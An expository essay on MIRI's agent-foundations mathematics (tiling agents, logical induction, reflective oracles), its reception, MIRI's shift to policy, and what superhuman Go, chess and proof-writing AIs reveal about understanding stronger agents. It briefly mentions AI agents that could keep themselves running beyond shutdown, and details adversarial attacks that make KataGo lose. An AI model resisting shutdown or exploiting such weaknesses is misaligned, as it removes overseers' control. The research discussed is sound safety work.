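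Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof showed such a system should exist but not how to compute it. Fallenstein later found that such a system was open to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the systems based on proofs, so an agent with this kind of self-trust could still put off pressing the button for ever.

### Trust between agents that weigh probabilities

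In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that probabilistic agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, and describes these results as mathematical sketches.

By their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. An agent's properties tile if it trusts its later self. The definition also applies between people and AIs. A person can ask whether she would have reason to wish an AI's design were different, which is one way of asking whether the AI is aligned with her. An AI trusts people if it doesn't want to interfere when they try to change it or switch it off.

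The agents in these results follow updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $100, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. Beforehand, though, a commitment to pay is worth

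0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

on average. Many agents would therefore want to rewrite themselves before the toss. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no need to.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think, so nobody punishes an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python. Then for any plan that involves self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent doesn't have to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict, because it has already settled all its future actions.

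A more realistic agent makes each choice when it arises, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose somebody asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to choose red the other time, red is the better choice now. It could therefore end up with $5 instead of $10, so it would have a reason to change how it decides.

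Demski and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't face traps like this, and prove that it won't prefer to modify its later choices, even though it knows only the rule it will use to make them. This satisfies Vinge's principle, but only under strong restrictions. A modification can change only one later choice and can't lead to further modifications. The agent must also value its best future action at least as highly as it would if it knew what that action was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

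They hope to do better with logical induction, an earlier MIRI method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. But such a system's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an updateless agent that acted on the commitments it would have made at that stage might choose very badly.

### Systems that do not act on proofs

A theorem about agents that wait for a proof before they act may seem irrelevant to today's AIs, which learn from data and act without one. Kumar (2017), who had worked with Fallenstein on HOL4, said in a presentation on formal methods that proofs about AI were premature because it was still unclear what they should prove. But he thought formal methods could already help with Vingean reflection.

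Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged in 2014 that their assumption was unrealistic, but argued that logic is still a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of an agent's future versions, even if it is a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. This argument works best for handwritten programs. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds a great many learned values, and nobody knows how to state in those terms what it would mean for the network to keep its goals.

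MIRI also defended idealised models by comparing them with early work on chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody could build that player, but the description gave programmers the concepts they needed to understand practical chess programs. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that their own models would give researchers the concepts to understand how an agent could trust its successor. The comparison explains their aim, but it is not evidence that formal proof is the right idealisation for systems that learn.

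A better reply is that the difficulty doesn't depend on proofs. An agent that copies itself, or just keeps thinking, needs some reason to believe its later conclusions will be true. The agent with the button went wrong because it trusted its later conclusions without limit, and it would have reasoned the same way whatever method its future self used to reach them.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) supports this reply by showing that the obstacle also arises in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The proof of Löb's theorem still works if we replace "T proves" with "the agent believes", provided that the agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its beliefs, is aware of what it believes, and can think about sentences that refer to themselves. The most common logic of belief includes an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction,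 but Ahrenbach shows that allowing self-referential sentences in this logic implies that the agent does believe one.

Ahrenbach argues against defending these logics by excluding self-referential sentences. He says that people can reason about sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", and that any advanced AI will be able to as well. He proposes two weaker logics that avoid the obstacle.

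But no person believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and a neural network is unlikely to either. People often decide to think for another minute without proving that their thinking is sound, and they are usually right to do so. The obstacle shows that even a perfectly logical agent can't justify trusting its successor in the most obvious way. It leaves open whether a learned system could have good reason to trust its successor, or whether people could have good reason to trust an AI. People can also justify trusting their ordinary thinking by checking how well their past reasoning turned out, but the first AI to design something smarter than itself would have no earlier case to check.

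## What the mathematical programme achieved and why MIRI left it for policy

MIRI's main theorem, from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), describes an idealised reasoner. This reasoner, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. As proofs come in, it corrects itself by learning from how its earlier judgements turned out.

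Ordinary probability theory can't describe this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, and a conclusion can't be less probable than the premises that imply it. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she had never calculated it. I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950, fifteen years before his paper on ultraintelligent machines.

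### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 60 per cent has to buy and sell its shares at 60 cents. She sets new prices every day, while a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, proves and publishes theorems.

The traders in this market are computer programs that use the prices so far to determine what to buy or sell. Garrabrant and colleagues call a trader efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

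A trader's holdings have a value for each way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose, for example, that the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day for ever. Traders can also profit when prices are inconsistent with each other. Suppose mathematicians can prove "A or B" but can never prove either one alone. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings that must be worth at least $10.

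Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set prices that satisfy the criterion. Roughly, the program combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader would not buy or sell anything.

Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a statement could be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. This avoids the liar paradox in much the same way as Christiano and Yudkowsky's earlier system, which could be certain of its own probabilities only to within a small margin.

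### What the prices have to learn

*Logical Induction* derives many kinds of good reasoning from this one criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition behind the proofs. If some efficient method could find a pattern in mathematics that the prices didn't reflect, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. Since no trader can exploit the market, the prices must come to reflect the pattern.

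Nobody has calculated the digit of π whose position is 1 followed by a million zeros, so a sensible person would give a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7. If the market charged 15 cents for this statement and for similar ones about later and later digits, a trader could sell one share of each and gain 5 cents a share on average as the answers came in. If the market charged 5 cents, the trader could buy instead. The price of each new statement must therefore approach 10 cents, if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. Each price stays there until someone works out the digit, and then goes to $1 or to nothing, depending on whether it is a 7.

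The market also learns patterns that are certain. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and nobody can prove in general that it never outputs anything else. On day n, the market has to price the statement that the program's nth output will be 0, 1 or 2. A trader could buy a share whenever this price is below 99 cents, wait until the program finishes, collect $1, and then look for another. It would gain at least a cent each time and risk no more than $1 at once. If the price fell below 99 cents infinitely often, this trader would exploit the market. So from some day onwards the price must stay at 99 cents or more, even if the program needs a thousand years to produce each output.

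Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas. Ramanujan often produced them without proof, but after Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before he could check it.

Logical induction shows that a reasoner can have well-founded expectations about a calculation far too long for her to carry out. A superintelligence's decision would be the result of such a calculation. The chess observer in Arbital's thought experiment, who knew the rules but not all their consequences, was in a similar position to this reasoner.

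A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. If it assumes that next year it will give some statement a probability above 80 per cent, then under that assumption it already gives the statement a probability of at least about 80 per cent. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that relies on proof from trusting its later conclusions in a similar way. But the inductor is trusting its own later opinions about mathematics, which it forms by the same method with more time. It has no goals, so this result doesn't show how an agent could trust a successor to want the right things.

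### Why the guarantees are weak

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes a lot of computing power, and it has no way to select the questions worth working on. The theorems show that its probabilities will eventually be good, but they don't give a useful limit on how long that will take.

They also allow any finite number of mistakes, because a trader can make only a finite profit from them. Suppose someone has defined harm precisely, and the market has to price the statement that an AI will do no harm on its nth task. If the AI is harmless on a billion tasks and then disastrous on the next, the market may have priced the statement about that last task at 99 cents. A trader who had bet against it would make 99 cents on each share, once. The market would still satisfy the criterion, even though one mistake of this kind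 is too many for people.

Garrabrant and colleagues note a related limit on general claims. No computable method can always become certain of a rule after seeing it hold in case after case and also have beliefs that become fully consistent in the end. A logical inductor can therefore be nearly certain that the program's next output will be 0, 1 or 2 and still doubt forever that all its outputs will be. "This AI will never do harm" is a general claim of the same sort.

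Even good probabilities can look badly calibrated for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each cluster are all true if a particular distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. The right probability for each new cluster is 50 per cent. But after a cluster of a billion true statements, the forecaster will have given 50 per cent to a billion statements that all turned out to be true. Forecasts about an AI could go wrong together in the same way if its behaviour on many tasks depended on one unknown fact, such as its goal.

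### Agents that can predict their equals

Unlike mathematical facts, other agents may change in response to forecasts. In 2015 Fallenstein and two colleagues introduced reflective oracles to deal with the endless regress of agents that simulate each other. One can ask this hypothetical device whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given figure, even if the program can consult the same oracle.

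A program might query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the figure in the question, which here is one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player likewise chooses heads half the time.

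With such an oracle, players can also have the "grain of truth" about each other that Kalai and Lehrer's result requires. This is hard to arrange because the best response to a set of possible strategies often lies outside that set. Several impossibility proofs followed Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 paper, including one by Foster and Young. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published a solution in 2016, but they did not state or prove it quite correctly for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor corrected this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

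Their set of strategies contains every strategy that an ordinary computer could follow, together with the best responses to beliefs about the set itself. In a repeated game whose rules the players know, play approaches an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. The same holds when the players don't know the rules, if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to her confidence in it, and acts for a while as if it were true.

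A computer can imitate these players more and more closely, but it can never calculate how close the imitation is. The proofs therefore show that mutual prediction involves no contradiction, but they don't provide a practical way to do it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Suppose two copies of an AI must each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard game theory recommends betrayal, but an agent that regards its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose may cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a reasoner that prefers simple explanations will expect others to be somewhat similar to itself,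 because a world of similar agents takes less information to describe.

These results apply to agents that can all use the same oracle, so none can do a kind of calculation that the others can't. A person facing a superintelligence might have assigned zero probability to the strategy it was following, in which case the guarantee wouldn't apply to her. She would also have less reason to treat her own choices as evidence of what it would do. The proofs give her no method for predicting the superintelligence, though they don't show that she couldn't.

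### What reviewers made of the work

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation considering a large grant to MIRI, tried to assess the value of this mathematics. It asked for MIRI's best recent results and received five. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on the proof checker HOL4. The foundation consulted four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, and commissioned reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its staff, spent about a hundred hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

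Most of the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The foundation compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was better received, and its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning, which makes this objection stronger.

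MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have enough time to discuss the work with its researchers. That was a fair prediction to make, but it isn't evidence that the work succeeded, because it fits failure equally well. The foundation decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000. It said that its judgement was uncertain, that few other people worked on the problem, and that MIRI had been early to explain why AI might not share human values. MIRI (2016) announced that the $500,000 was its largest grant to date.

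The reviewers had hardly looked at logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after seeing a presentation. A year later an outstanding machine learning researcher gave it a very positive review. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), this review was one of the main reasons for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The foundation was still sceptical of the research's value because of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a fair chance that the work would prove extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other AI safety research.

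*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes the main doubts from Dewey's own 2017 assessment. AIXI and the theory of prediction behind it are mathematically close to MIRI's work, but they don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Dewey thought MIRI's descriptions of ideal reasoning might likewise be "too taxing to be usefully applied to any practical AI system".

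Whether this is a serious failing depends on what MIRI's mathematics was for, and Rice and Manheim found that people disagreed about this. They distinguish four arguments for the research:

| Argument | What the mathematics would provide |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about safety, with no claim that this research matters most |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which nobody could make an advanced AI safe |
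| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one AI that people understand |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any given agent will do, even one whose workings nobody can read |

The prediction argument is much more ambitious than precise specification, because it requires a theory that covers every advanced AI, not just an AI that people have built to be understood. Rice and Manheim could find nobody at MIRI who made this argument, although critics such as Dewey seemed to attribute it to MIRI. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, said he was working towards such a theory and compared it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas will behave without following each molecule.

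MIRI's defenders mostly argued for deconfusion. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) gives the example of infinity. At ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he could learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out. He thinks people had been confused about AI in the same way. He recalls, for example, people claiming around 1998 that an AI smart enough to kill us would be smart enough to see that it shouldn't, or that nothing could be dangerously smarter than us because any computer can imitate any other.

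His examples show that clearer concepts can be worth a great deal, but not that MIRI's mathematics supplied the ones developers need. Soares writes more modestly that logical induction gives "at least a clue" about why mathematicians use words like "probably". He also acknowledges that he had only abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations, that his colleagues were becoming less confused. Rohin Shah objected that a theory of this kind would be too imprecise to support the further steps needed to reach a working AI. Christiano suspected that good reasoning is too messy in its details for an elegant theory to capture. The success of trained neural networks fits his suspicion but doesn't prove it, since people can build something that works before anyone has a theory of it.

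### From private research to a call for a halt

MIRI adopted its present name in 2013, when it turned mainly to technical research. In 2017 it shifted most of its effort to a new programme that relied more on engineering, and Soares described this publicly in 2018. He thought any system built on principles like those of current AI would be too opaque to make safe. Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore wanted to replace the usual way of training neural networks with a new basis for AI that people could understand from the start. They hired engineers to write software to test their ideas.

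MIRI kept the technical details private. It had worried before that its insights might help people build dangerous AI. According to Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Soares also said that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, and that a paper on it would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". The secrecy may have been sensible, but it meant that outsiders could not check whether the programme was making progress.

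MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that its 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirmed that there had been less concrete progress than expected. Soares's judgement did not extend to logical induction or the other mathematics that MIRI had published, and some of MIRI's researchers continued that kind of work.

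Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, announced the turn to policy in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). He wrote that researchers were very unlikely to learn how to make smarter-than-human AI safe in time to prevent human extinction, and he included MIRI among those who had made little progress. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI researchers' median estimate was nine years until AI reached roughly human-level generality.

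Bourgon also had a more hopeful reason, which was that politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking those present how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI therefore made its first priority an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

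One of his colleagues dissented in the same post, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning and should work on safety standards and evidence that could persuade regulators. MIRI kept some research going at first, but by June 2024 it had parted ways with its agent foundations researchers (MIRI 2024). A reader objected that the point of a pause is to gain time for research, so an organisation that wants a pause should also want to support that research. This is a good objection to giving up research altogether, though a small organisation may reasonably leave the research to others.

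In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty to show that a worldwide halt was possible. The team had compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI had by then grown much larger than it was when Open Philanthropy reviewed it. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 (MIRI, 2025).

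MIRI's work in 2026 has been mostly public argument. According to its *Announcing* (2026), MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service, and published an article in *The Hill* asking the US government to lead a worldwide halt. A conference workshop accepted six papers from the Technical Governance Team. In a later memo, MIRI warns that AI agents may soon be able to keep themselves running without people, so that nobody could simply shut them down.

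### What MIRI still believes it can predict

MIRI continued to forecast danger through all these changes. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone built a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe would be the most likely outcome. Like the earlier mathematics, this warning relies on outcome prediction. MIRI had hoped to use outcome prediction to design an AI that people could justifiably trust before they switched it on, but now uses it mainly to argue that nobody should build a superhuman AI yet.

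MIRI's warnings could be right even if its mathematics never proved useful, because they don't depend on the theorems. Nothing in logical induction or the work on reflective oracles implies that a superintelligence would harm anyone. The failure of the 2017 programme gives the warnings only weak support. It is some evidence that designing a trustworthy AI is hard, but the programme could also have failed because MIRI chose a poor approach, as several of its reviewers suspected.

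Bourgon still thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people shouldn't try to make one safe with their present abilities. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people. This depends on Bostrom's idea that an enhanced human mind might keep its original motives. A reader of Bourgon's post doubted that good motives would be enough, because even the nicest person could destroy everyone by accident after thinking for what felt like millions of years. Others replied that such a mind would also be far better at avoiding mistakes. People would again have to decide, before creating it, whether to trust someone much smarter than themselves.

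## What game programs and AI proofs show about understanding superior play

Programs have beaten the best humans at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. These systems let us test two claims. Vinge's goldfish comparison implies that people could not grasp why a far superior player's choices work. Yudkowsky's chess example implies that people can predict that such a player will win, but not which moves it will make. The evidence so far counts against the first claim and adds a condition to the second.

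### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it could discover ideas that no human game contained. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position further in that direction has more of the concept. They looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero selected from those it had searched and rejected.

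Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to another network. They showed that network example positions for the concept and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. They dropped the 97.6 per cent of concepts that failed, and then 27.1 per cent of the rest because they were not new compared with human play. At those rates, only 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates would survive.

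Four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. They first tried positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions involving the same concept. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

All four grandmasters improved, but the experiment was small. A gain of 6 points could be a single extra right answer, and practice alone may explain part of the larger gains. The selection of concepts limits the result more. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples. The rejected concepts may have been meaningless, or they may have contained knowledge useful only to AlphaZero, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It therefore shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman player knows, but not how much they can learn.

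Some evidence suggests that the rest would look unfamiliar. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65 per cent. Human concepts evidently describe those layers badly, but people might still learn concepts that describe them better, as the four grandmasters did.

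### How professional Go players changed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory and each other's stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016. Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo's play had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied what the rest of the profession did next. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, they used KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, to compare the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the best move KataGo could find.

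The quality of human Go play had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players began to leave known sequences earlier, and their new moves got better. Before 2016, a move that departed from known sequences scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09.

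The professionals had probably learned something more general than a set of the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of the human moves in the study matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. Nobody could have memorised answers to all these new positions.

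The study compares two periods, so it can't prove that the programs caused the change, though no other explanation fits the timing as well. It also used one AI to judge moves that people may have learned from other AIs, so if players copied a bad habit that the programs shared, it would have counted as an improvement.

A professional who predicted KataGo's move by choosing his own would have been right about 40 per cent of the time in these positions. This is consistent with Vinge's law, which rules out only exact prediction.

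### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to see how it would respond in any position. It learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead.

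Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a new attacker, which found a better strategy. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

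More searching helped KataGo, but not enough. The new attacker's results against the original KataGo, without the repair, were:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Yet the program that attacks it is so bad at Go that it loses to amateurs.

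People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same method against several leading Go programs.

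Elo ratings can't describe this situation because they give each player a single number. If the attacker is rated below an amateur, and the amateur far below KataGo, the attacker should almost never beat KataGo. Someone who relied on these ratings would have been nearly certain that KataGo would win, and would have been wrong in 97 games out of 100. Inferring that a program will win because it is stronger is therefore sound only when its opponent resembles those it has already beaten.

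KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won up to 92 per cent of its games with a slight variation on the old trick. A different attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.

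The second defence was an arms race in which Tseng and colleagues, over nine rounds, trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train that KataGo, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo did a moderate amount of search. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, which was also vulnerable to rings. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case for defence, since the programs are vastly better than people and there are few legal moves to defend against. Human novices can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

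The attack on KataGo does not show that people could beat a superintelligence in the same way. The attacking program could train indefinitely against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, and its training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. A superintelligence in conflict with people might notice that it was losing and change its strategy. Developers have an advantage before they release a system because they can attack a frozen copy, but the failed defences suggest that they could keep finding weaknesses without knowing how many were left.

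### Checking a proof and understanding it

Unlike a Go program's moves, which come without reasons, a proof should contain all the reasons for its conclusion. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in mathematics, all from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent in *On mass-produced math*.

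People can know that such a proof is correct without understanding it. The program Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is much easier than following the proof. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

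Conversely, a step that is obvious to people can be hard to prove formally. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, discusses a classic proof that depends on a computer being able to combine some simple yes-or-no answers quickly. This is so obvious that Fortnow didn't mention it when he presented the proof a year earlier, but proving it in Lean is very complicated.

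Fortnow learned as a student that a person can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. He understood the result properly only years later, when he helped write a different proof of it. He also gave up on fully understanding several other famous proofs, all by humans. So when people fail to understand an AI's proof, that is not by itself a sign that the AI has a different kind of mind.

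### From "alien craziness" to a lecture

The most revealing case is the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns large systems of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The conjecture is that even when some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 per cent is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

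OpenAI's release included a proof of the conjecture, with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz had been working on the problem since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him that evening. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help. Aaronson wrote the next day that it seemed no human had yet understood more than a few of the 372 results, if any.

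Moshkovitz then spent nearly all her time on the proof, working with Khot, Håstad and other colleagues, and with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson (2026) reports that by 30 October she had given two lectures on it and was about to give a third, on her "mental map" of the argument. She could now summarize the new construction as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard way to write a message with so much repetition that a reader can recover it despite many errors.

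This is strong evidence against the goldfish comparison, at least for an AI at this level. In less than four weeks, an idea that had looked alien to an expert became one she could explain at a whiteboard. She had help from an AI, but a goldfish couldn't learn mathematics even with a human's help.

People absorbed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis even faster. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. It held that, for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases. In late October OpenAI announced a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, two days after the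 news broke. Their proofs were simpler because they didn't try for the fastest possible method.

A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT had been "invaluable" in exploring approaches and formalising them. By then Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). These people could follow the result because it turned out to have a short explanation.

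Other proofs have had less attention. Anthropic published its own refutation of the hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on a preprint site that labels each paper with how well people understand it. This one is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen left open the question of how quickly the chance of winning falls when players with quantum devices play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that OpenAI's answer is right because a Lean version of the proof exists. He expects to need some time to digest the proof, though he could already see that it starts where his own paper stopped.

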